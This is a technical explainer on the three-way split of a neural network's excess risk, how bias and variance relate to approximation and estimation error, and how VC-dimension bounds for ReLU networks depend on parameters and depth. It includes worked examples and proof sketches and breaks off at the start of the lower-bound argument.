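# Approximation and estimation error in large neural networks, and why VC-dimension bounds are a loose guide to generalisation

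## Background: three sources of error in a trained network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training searches for values that make it predict well. A trained network's error on new data has three sources. Even the best values may not match the true relationship, and the error that remains with those values is the approximation error. Training has to choose values using a finite set of examples, which some values fit better by chance, and the extra error from choosing wrongly for this reason is the estimation error. Training may also stop before it finds the best fit to the examples, which adds an optimisation error. The textbook *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (Jentzen, Kuckuck and von Wurstemberger, 2023) follows this division, with separate parts on approximation, optimisation and generalisation before it combines the results into an estimate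 of the overall error.

### Networks, risk and training error

In supervised learning, each data point pairs an input x with a label y, and the task is to predict the label of a new input. In an example from Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the input lists six features of a coffee, including acidity, price and origin, and the label is a taster's score out of ten. The training data are the features and scores of coffees already tasted, and the aim is to predict the score of a coffee nobody has tasted.

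A feed-forward network computes its prediction in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function called the activation. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer has no activation. Without activations, the network would reduce to a linear map plus a constant, however many layers it had. The weights and added constants are the network's parameters. The architecture specifies the activation, the number of layers (the depth) and the number of neurons in each layer. The width is the number of neurons in the largest layer.

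Petersen and Zech draw a small network with three inputs, hidden layers of 4, 3 and 4 neurons, and two outputs. It has width four and 57 parameters. Its depth is three by their convention, which counts hidden layers, and four by that of *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which counts weight matrices. The value to use in a formula that contains the depth therefore depends on the formula's convention.

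A loss function scores each prediction against the true label. For numerical labels it is often the squared difference, and for classification it can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The theory assumes that the training examples and all future examples come independently from one unknown probability distribution. The definitions on which everything later depends are then short:

- The **risk** (test error) of a function f, written R(f), is its expected loss on a new example from the distribution.
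- The **empirical risk** (training error), written Rₙ(f), is its average loss on the n training examples.
- The **generalisation gap** of f is R(f) − Rₙ(f).
- The **hypothesis class** is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute as its parameters vary.
- The **Bayes error** is the lowest risk that any function at all could reach.

The Bayes error is usually above zero, because the same input can come with different labels, as when two people taste the same coffee and disagree. Risk also weights inputs by how often they occur. If the tasters never buy coffee under one euro, the table contains no data about cheap coffee, but cheap coffee will hardly ever need a prediction, so errors there add little to the risk. Because of this weighting, a guarantee can hold for every distribution at once, but it depends heavily on the assumption that future examples resemble past ones.

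### Splitting the excess risk

Nobody can compute the risk directly, since the distribution is unknown, so training minimises the empirical risk in its place. Let f₀ be the function with the lowest risk of all, so that R(f₀) is the Bayes error. Let f₁ be the function with the lowest risk in the hypothesis class, f₂ the function in the class with the lowest training error, and f₃ the network that training actually returns. (Assume for now that all of these exist.) The excess risk is R(f₃) − R(f₀). Adding and subtracting R(f₁) and R(f₂) leaves its value alone and sorts it into three brackets:

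R(f₃) − R(f₀) = [R(f₁) − R(f₀)] + [R(f₂) − R(f₁)] + [R(f₃) − R(f₂)]

From left to right these are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. The identity is pure bookkeeping and holds for any loss function. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, credit the version without the last bracket to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose 1974 book on pattern recognition they regard as the founding of statistical learning theory. (The split into bias and variance, as their title warns, is a different one.)

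The last term, optimisation error, comes from *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007), which adds computing time to the analysis. Training error only approximates the risk, so there may be little point in minimising it very precisely. The optimiser is therefore allowed to stop once the training error is within a tolerance ρ of its minimum. If the number of examples is the main limit, ρ can be made as small as one likes, leaving only approximation and estimation error to balance. If computing time is the main limit, a larger ρ leaves time to process more examples, which can lower the risk overall.

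Bottou and Bousquet compared four gradient methods on this basis. Ordinary gradient descent uses all n examples at every step, whereas stochastic gradient descent uses one, and the leading term of the time it needs to reach a given tolerance does not depend on n. In their asymptotic analysis, the stochastic methods were the worst at minimising the training error but reached the lowest risk for a fixed amount of computation. The analysis assumed models linear in their parameters and convex losses, so it is only a guide for neural networks.

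The optimisation error can be negative if it is defined as a difference of risks, because f₂ fits the training examples best and a network that fits them a little less well may predict better. Jiao and colleagues instead define it as the gap in *training* error between f₃ and f₂, which can never be negative. When many settings of a large network's parameters fit the data perfectly, they all have zero optimisation error under this second definition. But Brown and Ali point out that two functions that both minimise the training error can have different risks. Bottou and Bousquet assumed for simplicity that the minimiser was unique. It generally is not in a network with more parameters than examples, so the size of the estimation error depends on which minimiser one takes as f₂.

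### Why the generalisation gap is not the estimation error

The estimation error is the difference in risk between two functions, f₂ and f₁, whereas the generalisation gap is the difference between a single function's risk and its training error. The two quantities can be very different. A class that contains only one function has zero estimation error because there is no choice to make, but on any particular sample that function's training error will differ somewhat from its risk. Similarly, if the labels are so noisy that the Bayes error is 0.2, a network that fits every noisy label exactly has zero training error. Its gap therefore equals its risk, which is at least 0.2 even if the network predicts almost as well as any function could.

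The difference is easy to miss because the literature uses the same terms for different quantities. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses "generalization error" for the excess over the best network in the class. Petersen and Zech use it for the largest difference between risk and training error over the class. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, describes another variant, in which the approximation error is the whole risk of f₁, including the Bayes error.

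The two quantities do have a connection, and most classical bounds rest on it. Write Δ for the largest value of |R(f) − Rₙ(f)| over all functions f in the class, and insert training errors into the estimation error:

R(f₂) − R(f₁) = [R(f₂) − Rₙ(f₂)] + [Rₙ(f₂) − Rₙ(f₁)] + [Rₙ(f₁) − R(f₁)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because f₂ has the lowest training error in the class. Each outer bracket is at most Δ, so the estimation error is at most 2Δ. If training stops within ρ of the minimum, the same steps show that the estimation and optimisation errors sum to at most 2Δ + ρ.

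A guarantee that Δ is small is called uniform convergence. It covers every function in the class, even though training returns only one, because f₂ depends on the data. For a function fixed in advance, the training error is an average of n independent losses and gets close to the risk as n grows. But training chose f₂ for its low error on these same examples, so its training error tends to underestimate its risk. A bound over the whole class covers f₂ whichever function it turns out to be. A small Δ forces the estimation error to be small, but a large Δ doesn't imply a large estimation error, since the function with the large gap may be one that training never returns.

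### A worked example: averaging within bins

A simple regression problem makes all of these quantities computable by hand. Inputs x are uniformly distributed on the interval from 0 to 1, the true function is f(x) = x, and each label is x plus independent noise with mean zero and variance 0.2. There are n = 1,200 training examples. The method divides the interval into k equal bins and, for any input, predicts the average of the training labels in its bin. The hypothesis class is the set of functions that are constant on each bin, so it has k parameters.

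Under squared loss, the Bayes error is the noise variance, 0.2. The excess risk is the mean squared distance between the prediction and the true function. The bin averages minimise the training error exactly, so the optimisation error is zero.

The constant that minimises the approximation error in a bin is the value at its midpoint. In a bin of width 1/k, the mean squared distance from the midpoint to a random point is 1/(12k²), the variance of a uniform distribution of that width.

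For the estimation error, each bin receives about n/k examples. An average of n/k labels with noise variance 0.2 has variance 0.2k/n, and that is how far, in mean square, the bin's prediction strays from the midpoint value. (The spread of x within the bin adds another 1/(12kn), which is small enough to ignore.)

The excess risk is then about 1/(12k²) + 0.2k/n. Its derivative in k is zero when k³ = n/1.2 = 1,000, so the best number of bins is 10.

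| Bins k | Approximation error | Estimation error | Excess risk | Risk | Expected training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0003 | 0.0212 | 0.2212 | 0.2205 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 | 0.2025 | 0.1992 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.2167 | 0.1833 |

Two bins and a hundred bins give similar excess risks, but the excess is mostly approximation error with two bins and mostly estimation error with a hundred. With two bins, an error of 0.0208 would remain even with unlimited data, and reducing it would take more bins. With a hundred bins, ten times the data would cut the excess risk to about a tenth.

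The training error falls throughout the table, even after the risk has started to rise. At k = 100 the generalisation gap is about 0.033, twice the estimation error. It is twice as large because a bin's average is closer to the bin's own labels than the midpoint value is, which lowers the training error below the risk of f₁ by about 0.2k/n, and the same difference between the average and the midpoint value raises the risk above that of f₁ by the same amount.

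At the best k, the estimation error is twice the approximation error, and one more bin would reduce the approximation error by as much as it increased the estimation error. The best k grows as the cube root of n, and the excess risk at the best k is 1/(4k²), so eight times the data would raise the best k to 20 and cut the excess risk to a quarter. The excess risk therefore falls as n to the power −2/3. This agrees with the classical exponent 2β/(2β + d) that Jiao and colleagues derive for networks, up to logarithmic factors, if the smoothness β of the target and the number of inputs d are both 1.

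### The classical expectation and the puzzle of large networks

According to classical theory, every family of predictors should behave like the bins. A larger class contains better functions, so its approximation error falls, but a fixed number of examples is no longer enough to distinguish all its functions, so its estimation error rises. The risk should therefore be U-shaped when plotted against the size of the class, and choosing a model means finding the bottom of the U. For networks, the classical measure of size is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. It grows with the number of parameters.

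Successful networks often lie far beyond the point where that curve should have turned upwards. Petersen and Zech plot well-known entries in the ImageNet image-classification contest, which had 1.2 million training images. Every network plotted has more parameters than there were training images, and the largest has about a thousand times as many. Neal describes experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) on handwritten digits and small photographs, using networks with one hidden layer. As the layer widened, test error fell, then levelled off and did not rise again.

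None of this contradicts the classical results, which are upper bounds. Petersen and Zech stress that these bounds do not prove learning impossible for networks of this size. In the bin example, the reasoning can fail because the estimate 0.2k/n assumed that every bin held data. Once k is far above 1,200, most bins are empty, almost every filled bin holds a single example, and the training error is practically zero whatever the method predicts in the empty bins. If it predicts 0 there, the excess risk approaches 1/3 as k grows. If it copies the nearest filled bin, the excess risk levels off near 0.2, and if it draws straight lines between filled bins, near 0.13. All three methods do much worse than ten bins, but their solutions come from the same class and fit the training data equally well, so the number of parameters cannot explain why their risks differ. For large networks, it remains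 an open question what, if not the size of the class, determines whether the solution found by training will predict well.

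## How bias and variance differ from approximation and estimation error

The three-part split of the excess risk applies to a network trained on one sample, while the bias-variance decomposition covers all the training sets of the same size that the distribution could have produced, and how much the trained model changes from one to another. Many writers treat bias as another name for approximation error and variance as another name for estimation error. Brown and Ali list examples from a popular textbook, several conference papers and university lecture slides.

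The difference matters because experimenters can measure bias and variance directly, but not approximation and estimation error. They can train a network on several samples to see how much its predictions vary. Measuring its estimation error would require f₁, the best function in the class, which nobody knows how to find for a large network.

### The decomposition for squared loss

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought the decomposition into machine learning. Fix an input x and a number of examples n. Under squared loss the best prediction f₀(x) is the average label at x. Write E_D for the average over all training sets of size n (and over any randomness in training, such as the initial weights), and let f̄(x) = E_D[f₃(x)] be the average prediction of the trained model. The error at x splits into two parts:

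f₃(x) − f₀(x) = [f₃(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f₀(x)]

Now square both sides and average over training sets. The second bracket is the same for every training set and the first averages to zero, so the cross-term disappears:

E_D[(f₃(x) − f₀(x))²] = (f̄(x) − f₀(x))² + E_D[(f₃(x) − f̄(x))²]

The first term on the right is the bias (some authors say "squared bias") and the second is the variance. Averaging over inputs and adding the label noise gives the expected risk:

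E_D[R(f₃)] = R(f₀) + bias + variance

Geman and colleagues illustrate the extremes with noisy points on a curve. Joining the points with straight lines gives no bias at the training inputs, but the variance there equals the noise variance. A method that returns the same function whatever the data has no variance, and its bias is the difference between that function and the true curve.

The sizes of the bias and variance terms depend on what one averages over. Some theoretical work holds the training inputs fixed and averages only over the noise in their labels. This leaves the expected risk unchanged, but counts differences from drawing other inputs as bias instead of variance.

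### Brown and Ali's theorem

The average model f̄ links the two decompositions. Inserting its risk into the expected estimation error gives

E_D[R(f₂)] − R(f₁) = [E_D[R(f₂)] − R(f̄)] + [R(f̄) − R(f₁)]

Brown and Ali call the first bracket the estimation variance and the second the estimation bias. Their theorem, with optimisation error defined as an expected difference in risk, is:

- bias = approximation error + estimation bias
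- variance = optimisation error + estimation variance

For squared loss, the proof needs only the fact that R(g) − R(f₀) is the mean squared distance between g and f₀ for any fixed function g. This follows from writing y − g(x) as [y − f₀(x)] + [f₀(x) − g(x)] and squaring it. The label noise y − f₀(x) averages to zero at every x, so the cross-term vanishes again.

Setting g = f̄ shows that the bias equals R(f̄) − R(f₀), and adding and subtracting R(f₁) gives the first line of the theorem. Substituting this bias into the formula for the expected risk gives E_D[R(f₃)] = R(f̄) + variance. The variance is therefore E_D[R(f₃)] − R(f̄), and adding and subtracting E_D[R(f₂)] gives the second line.

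Bias is the excess risk that would remain after averaging the predictions of models trained on every possible sample. Variance is the extra risk from using one of those models instead of the average. Estimation error contributes to both bias and variance.

### How bias can vanish in a class that is too small

The average model need not belong to the hypothesis class. Brown and Ali show this with regression stumps, which split the inputs at one threshold and predict one constant on each side. They average two stumps, with thresholds at 1.6 and 2.1. The result has three levels, so no single stump can compute it, and it fits the data better than any stump can. Here R(f̄) is below R(f₁), so the estimation bias is negative.

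Suppose, for example, that x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and that the true function equals 0 on the first third, ½ on the second and 1 on the last. Two stumps tie for the lowest risk. One splits at 1/3 and predicts 0 and ¾, and the other splits at 2/3 and predicts ¼ and 1. With plenty of data, training returns very nearly one or the other. If each is equally likely, the average model predicts 1/8, ½ and 7/8 on the three thirds.

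A second training method picks the same thresholds, but its models always predict 0 to the left of the threshold and 1 to the right. The average of these models predicts 0, ½ and 1, which are the true values.

| In units of 1/96 | Best-fitting stumps | Stumps from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 4 | 4 |
| Estimation bias | −3 | −4 |
| **Bias** | **1** | **0** |
| Estimation variance | 3 | 4 |
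| Optimisation error | 0 | 4 |
| **Variance** | **3** | **8** |
| **Excess risk** | **4** | **8** |

The best-fitting stumps have no estimation error, because no function in the class does better, yet their variance is three times their bias. The stumps from 0 to 1 have twice the excess risk of the best-fitting stumps. They have zero bias even though the class cannot represent the true function, so low bias is not evidence that a class is large enough.

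The algebra does imply one trade-off, between estimation bias and estimation variance. They sum to the expected estimation error, which cannot be negative, so if the estimation bias is −3, the estimation variance must be at least 3.

Brown and Ali looked for the effect in regression trees, which split the inputs repeatedly. They drew 1,000 training sets of 100 points from the curve x + 5 sin(2x), with noise of standard deviation 3. Beyond depth 6 the bias was about zero because a negative estimation bias roughly cancelled the approximation error. But they took the best of the 1,000 trained trees as f₁. The class of all trees of that depth may contain better ones, in which case their figures overstate both the approximation error and the size of the negative estimation bias.

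Under squared loss, estimation bias cannot be negative if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Classes of linear models with a fixed set of inputs are convex. Classes of networks of a fixed size generally are not, because the average of two networks with m hidden neurons each can require 2m hidden neurons.

In networks the estimation bias can also be positive. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that it deserves more attention than approximation error in flexible networks, because limited data and regularisation (any device that favours simpler solutions) can make the average model differ from the truth even when the class contains the truth. They trained an ensemble of small networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end. Regularisation kept the networks from fitting the oscillations, but their predictions agreed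 closely there, so the low variance did not reveal the error.

### Where the two decompositions agree, and where one fails

The two decompositions give the same numbers in the earlier example of averaging within bins. The expected average label in a bin is the midpoint value, so the average model is f₁ and the estimation bias is zero. There is also no optimisation error, so bias equals approximation error and variance equals expected estimation error.

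Brown and Ali state the same result for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising squared error. The result is exact if the true function is linear, but only approximate in small samples if the true function is curved and the inputs are random. For example, a line through the origin fitted to y = x² has an estimated slope of Σx³/Σx², and the average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages. The equality fails more clearly for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, because the penalty shrinks the average model away from f₁ and creates a positive estimation bias.

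Unlike the approximation-estimation split, the bias-variance split does not work for every loss, but it extends from squared loss to the Bregman divergences. Each Bregman divergence is defined by a convex function φ and measures how far φ at one point lies above its tangent line at another. Squared error comes from φ(y) = y², and another choice of φ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, only by a term that does not depend on the model. David Pfau's 2013 derivation, now available as *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025), covers the whole family. Brown and Ali also prove their theorem for the whole family, but the way models are averaged depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, the average is the geometric mean of the predicted probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

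For 0/1 loss, which counts mistakes, the natural average is the most common prediction. Suppose the correct label at some input is A, and 60% of trained models predict A while the rest predict B. The most common prediction is right, and using a randomly chosen model instead raises the expected error from 0 to 0.4. If only 40% predict A, the most common prediction is wrong, and using a randomly chosen model lowers the expected error from 1 to 0.6. The models disagree equally often in both cases, so a variance term that depends only on the predictions cannot show whether disagreement raises or lowers the error, which depends on the correct label.

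Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proved that no redefinition will fix this. He required a noise term that depends only on the labels, a variance that depends only on the predictions, and a bias that compares one central label with one central prediction. Among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences allow such a split, up to an invertible change of variable. This excludes both absolute error and 0/1 loss. The proof settled a question that Brown and Ali had left open.

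One can still compare risks under 0/1 loss. Following Gareth James, Brown and Ali define the bias effect as the risk of the majority vote minus the Bayes error, and the variance effect as the expected risk of a single model minus the risk of the vote. These effects split into approximation, estimation and optimisation parts as before. A vote among linear classifiers can have a curved boundary, so the estimation bias can be negative here too.

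### Does variance rise as networks grow?

The bias-variance decomposition is an identity, so it holds for a model of any size. The bias-variance trade-off is a separate claim that bias falls and variance rises as the model grows. Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". The identity does not imply this trade-off, since both terms can fall together if the expected risk falls too.

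Geman and colleagues found a clear trade-off for nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, which predict by averaging nearby examples, but their evidence on networks was weaker. They used 1,200 handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels and flipped each pixel with probability 0.2 to make the task harder. For most widths, they trained 50 networks with one hidden layer, each on 200 digits drawn from a pool of 600, and tested them on the other 600. They stopped training at the step with the lowest total error for that width.

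They described falling bias and rising variance as the basic trend, but also noted a "dip in variance" in the largest networks, which they attributed to convergence problems and early stopping. In his thesis, Neal re-examined their graph and pointed out that variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of it. In their separate test on a noise-free classification task with a sinusoidal boundary, he found that variance was already falling between 7 and 15 hidden neurons.

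The largest digit network had 256 inputs, 24 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which gives 6,418 parameters for 200 examples. The experiment had therefore already reached the overparameterised range, where later studies found falling variance. But the stopping time changed with the width, so the graph cannot separate the effects of width and training time. The trade-off was clearer when only training time varied. In a network with four hidden neurons, bias fell and variance rose steadily during training, and total error was lowest after about 100 steps.

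Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement without early stopping or other regularisation. For each width, they trained 50 networks with one hidden layer on resampled versions of the training data, and generally kept training long after the networks fitted every example. Bias and variance both fell with width on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits. Both fell even with only 100 training digits when the researchers tuned the step size for each width, but bias did not fall steadily when they used one step size for all widths.

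They then trained 100 networks per width, combining 10 training sets with 10 random seeds, to find out where the variance came from. As networks widened, the variance due to the random seed shrank, while the variance due to the choice of training set grew slowly and then levelled off. They call the part due to the seed "variance due to optimization", but it differs from Brown and Ali's optimisation error because it can be above zero even when every network fits its training data exactly.

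Linear regression suggests why the effect of sampling might level off. With p parameters, n examples and noise variance σ², the variance averaged over the training inputs is σ²p/n when p ≤ n. When p exceeds n, gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. The variance due to label noise is then σ²r/n, where r is the number of independent directions in that span and cannot exceed n. But a model that fits every noisy label has variance σ² at the training inputs because it reproduces the noise, and the formula does not show that the variance is small at new inputs.

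Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that variance first rises with width and then falls. They trained ResNet34, a standard image network with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the network's width setting from 2 to 64, where the usual value is 16. They split the 50,000 training images in half, trained a network on each half, and repeated this for three random splits. Half the squared distance between the two networks' predictions is an unbiased estimate of the variance, and subtracting it from the risk gives the bias.

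Bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. Variance was small compared with bias, so the risk fell throughout. The same pattern in bias and variance held for other architectures and data sets, and for cross-entropy loss. When Yang and colleagues replaced some training labels with random ones, the variance peak grew large enough to make the risk fall, rise and fall again (double descent). Deeper networks generally had lower bias but slightly higher variance, by around 0.01.

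The two studies are consistent if Neal and colleagues mostly measured widths beyond the variance peak, and Neal's thesis mentions an early hump in some of the graphs. Neal and colleagues' resampled training sets shared many examples, which tends to understate the variance. Yang and colleagues avoided this overlap by using disjoint halves, but they trained only six networks per width. They conjecture that regularisation makes the variance fall after the peak. Neal and colleagues saw it fall without any explicit regularisation, so a penalty on the weights cannot be necessary.

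Yang and colleagues also derived the variance peak in a simple model, a two-layer linear network whose first layer stays random. Let γ ≤ 1 be the number of hidden neurons divided by the number of inputs. With noise-free labels, very many examples and almost no penalty on the weights, the risk is 1 − γ and the variance is γ(1 − γ), which peaks at γ = ½. The rest of the risk is bias, (1 − γ)².

In this limit there is enough data that all of the variance comes from the random first layer. For any fixed first layer, the best output weights leave an error of 1 − γ, which is the approximation error of the trainable part of the network. The bias is smaller because averaging over many first layers produces a function that no single first layer can represent, as with the stumps. Variance can therefore peak even when there is no estimation error.

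Measurements from 2026 show no single pattern either. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) includes an experiment on an image network that combines weights trained separately on satellite photographs and traffic signs. The experiment used 20 training sets for each data size and the cross-entropy decomposition, and the number of trainable parameters that gave the lowest expected test error changed with the amount of data. Nor does bias always fall steadily as models grow. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in a random-feature model of image-generating diffusion networks, bias fell steadily with model size in one configuration but fell to a minimum and then rose in another.

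The available figures for large language models measure a different variance, which is how much one trained model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put each question to the same model at least 30 times and averaged over the randomness in its prompts and answers. In the Qwen3 family, which they tested up to 32 billion parameters, total error fell as the models got larger. Variance made up a shrinking share of the error on easy questions and a constant or growing share on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. These figures do not measure how much the answers would change if the developers had trained the model on another sample. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would have no variance by this measure, however sensitive it was to its training data.

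## How parameters and depth determine a network's VC dimension

Bias and variance describe the models that training produces, whereas classical theory bounds estimation error using the size of the whole hypothesis class. Most classes contain infinitely many functions, so size is measured by the number of ways a class can label a given number of inputs. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension summarises that count. A ReLU network's VC dimension can be far larger than its number of parameters, because it also grows with depth.

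### Growth function, shattering and VC dimension

A network with a numerical output can be treated as a function that labels each input 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise. Any function that labels inputs 0 or 1 gives a fixed set of m inputs a list of m labels. A class of such functions can produce at most 2^m different lists, even if the class is infinite.

- The **growth function** Π(m) is the largest number of different lists that any choice of m inputs produces.
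- The class **shatters** a set of m inputs if all 2^m lists appear.
- The **VC dimension** is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

A model class has a VC dimension of at least three if it shatters even one set of three points. Lines in the plane do this, because a line can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways. No line can separate the middle one of three points in a row from the outer two, but that doesn't lower the VC dimension.

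If the VC dimension is d, the growth function Π(m) equals 2^m up to m = d and is at most a polynomial of degree d after that. This polynomial bound makes uniform convergence possible. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, derives it from the fact that the number of labellings a class produces on a set never exceeds the number of subsets it shatters. No shattered subset has more than d elements, and counting the subsets with at most d elements gives Π(m) ≤ (em/d)^d for m ≥ d. With d = 10, a hundred inputs have about 1.3 × 10^30 conceivable labellings, and the class can produce at most 1.9 × 10^13 of them.

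### Why a parameter count is not enough

In the simplest classes, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. A threshold on a line returns 1 when x ≥ a and 0 otherwise, so its only parameter is a. It can give a single point either label, but it can't label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0, so its VC dimension is 1.

A linear classifier in d dimensions returns 1 when w·x + b is positive. It has d + 1 parameters, the d weights and the constant b, and its VC dimension is also d + 1. It can shatter the d + 1 points consisting of the origin and the d unit vectors. For any labelling of these points with +1 and −1, it classifies them all correctly if each weight equals the label of its unit vector and b equals half the label of the origin. The score is b at the origin and wᵢ + b at the i-th unit vector, where b is too small to change the sign of wᵢ.

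No set of d + 2 points can be shattered. Appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every point gives d + 2 vectors in d + 1 dimensions, so one of them, z, must be a weighted sum of the others. The appended coordinate forces the coefficients to add up to 1, so at least one is positive. No choice of weights can give label 1 to the points with positive coefficients and label 0 to all the rest, including z. The score at z is the same weighted sum of the other points' scores. If those points have the required labels, the ones with positive coefficients contribute positive amounts, and the rest contribute zero or more because their coefficients and scores are both at most zero. The score at z is then positive, so z gets label 1 instead of 0.

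A network's VC dimension can be smaller or larger than its number of parameters. For example, a network with 784 inputs, a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons with no activation functions, and one output has 786,001 parameters. Its VC dimension is only 785 because it can compute only linear classifiers.

The class sign(sin(wx)) has a single parameter w and an infinite VC dimension. The web page *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives the standard proof. A slightly simplified version uses the points 10^-i for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Any desired labels can be produced with w = π(1 + Σ 10^i), where the sum runs over each i whose point should be negative. For example, if the first and third of three points should be negative, w = 1,011π. The products wx are then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Whole multiples of 2π don't affect the sine, which leaves 1.1π,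 0.11π and 1.011π, so the signs are minus, plus and minus. The same formula works for any number of points.

The decimal digits of w encode the labels, which can be recovered because the sine oscillates rapidly. Two kinds of restriction make the VC dimension finite. *Structure of universal formulas* (2023) covers families built from Pfaffian functions, which satisfy polynomial differential equations involving themselves and earlier functions in a chain. All these families have finite VC dimension. Exponentials are Pfaffian, but the sine is Pfaffian only on a bounded interval, where it oscillates finitely many times.

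Finite precision also limits the VC dimension. A class whose members can each be described in B bits contains at most 2^B functions (*Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, 2026). Shattering m points requires at least 2^m functions, so the VC dimension is at most B. If a computer stores w in 32 bits, the sine class has a VC dimension of at most 32.

### The bounds for networks of a given size

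Let W be the number of parameters in a network, U the number of units (neurons) and L the number of layers, including the output layer. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) nearly settled how the VC dimension of ReLU networks depends on these numbers, and collected the best results for other activations. The table gives the largest VC dimension possible for a given W and L, up to constant factors.

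| Activation | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Step function | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear functions | WL log(W/L) | WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial functions | WL log(W/L) | WL² + WL log W |

The upper bounds hold for every architecture of the stated size. The lower bounds hold for specially built architectures, so an ordinary one may have a much smaller VC dimension than the lower bound. The same bounds apply to the pseudodimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for numerical outputs, because the two are equal for networks of this kind.

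With step activations, depth affects the VC dimension only through the number of parameters, but with ReLU it also multiplies the bound. The upper and lower bounds for ReLU agree up to a constant unless the depth L is nearly as large as the number of parameters W, which happens only in extremely deep and narrow networks. No one has yet closed the remaining gap. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) establishes an exact approximation rate for networks with bounded weights, and a tighter VC upper bound would extend this result to unbounded weights.

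Bartlett and colleagues also proved a bound of order WU for networks with U units, and built networks that attain it. This bound is smaller than WL log W only when layers average fewer than about log W units. Most practical networks have wider layers, so WL log W is the tighter bound for them.

### The upper bound: cutting weight space into cells

The proof of the upper bound fixes m inputs and lets the W parameters vary, whereas we usually think of a network as having fixed weights and a changing input. Each setting of the parameters is a point in a W-dimensional weight space, and the task is to count how many different lists of m labels the network produces as this point moves.

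A ReLU network is hard to analyse because its units switch on and off. But while the pattern of active units stays the same, the output on each input is a polynomial in the weights. The proof therefore divides weight space into cells where the pattern on the m inputs is fixed, and counts the cells.

Warren's lemma limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can produce. For q polynomials of degree at most D in v variables, with v no larger than q, the limit is 2(2eqD/v)^v, so the exponent is the number of variables rather than the number of polynomials, as it would be if all 2^q patterns could occur. For example, ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 regions, each with one sign pattern, although ten signs have 1,024 combinations.

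Let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i, and Vᵢ the number of parameters in layers 1 to i together. The proof goes through the layers in order:

1. In the first layer, the total input to each unit is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it is a polynomial of degree 1 in the weights. There are mk₁ of these polynomials, one for each unit and each of the m inputs. Their signs determine which units are active, and Warren's lemma limits the number of cells.
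2. Inside one cell, each first-layer unit either passes on its total input or returns zero. The second layer multiplies these outputs by further weights, so the total inputs to its units are polynomials of degree at most 2 in V₂ variables. Their signs cut the cell into smaller ones.
3. In general, layer i involves mkᵢ polynomials of degree at most i in Vᵢ variables. It cuts each existing cell into at most 2(2emikᵢ/Vᵢ)^Vᵢ pieces.
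4. The last layer has one unit, and the sign of its total input is the network's label. The same formula therefore limits how many lists of labels occur within a cell.

Multiplying these factors bounds the growth function, provided m is at least the sum of the Vᵢ. If the network shatters the m inputs, all 2^m labellings occur, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

m ≤ L + Σ Vᵢ log₂(2emikᵢ/Vᵢ)

The left side grows linearly in m and the right side only logarithmically, so the inequality must fail once m is large enough. (For example, m ≤ 1,000 log₂ m fails once m exceeds about 13,750.) Each Vᵢ is at most W, so the Vᵢ sum to at most WL. Solving for m then gives a VC dimension of at most order WL log W.

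The same argument explains why the bound for step activations does not depend on depth. Inside a cell, every step unit returns a constant, 0 or 1, so the next layer's total inputs depend only on that layer's own weights, and the exponents add up to W instead of WL. With piecewise polynomial activations, the degree of the polynomials can grow exponentially with depth, and its logarithm adds the term WL² to the bound.

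To bound the VC dimension in terms of the number of units, U, Bartlett and colleagues wrote the network's label as a logical formula made of polynomial inequalities. Each unit can be in either of two states, so the number of inequalities grows exponentially with U. A theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum bounds the VC dimension by about the number of parameters, W, times the logarithm of the number of inequalities, which gives a bound of about WU.

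### The lower bound: storing labels in the digits of a weight

Proving a lower bound requires an example of a network and a set of inputs that it shatters. Bartlett and colleagues refined a method from 1998 that, like the sine example, stores labels as digits. A ReLU network cannot oscillate without limit, so its layers have to extract the digits.

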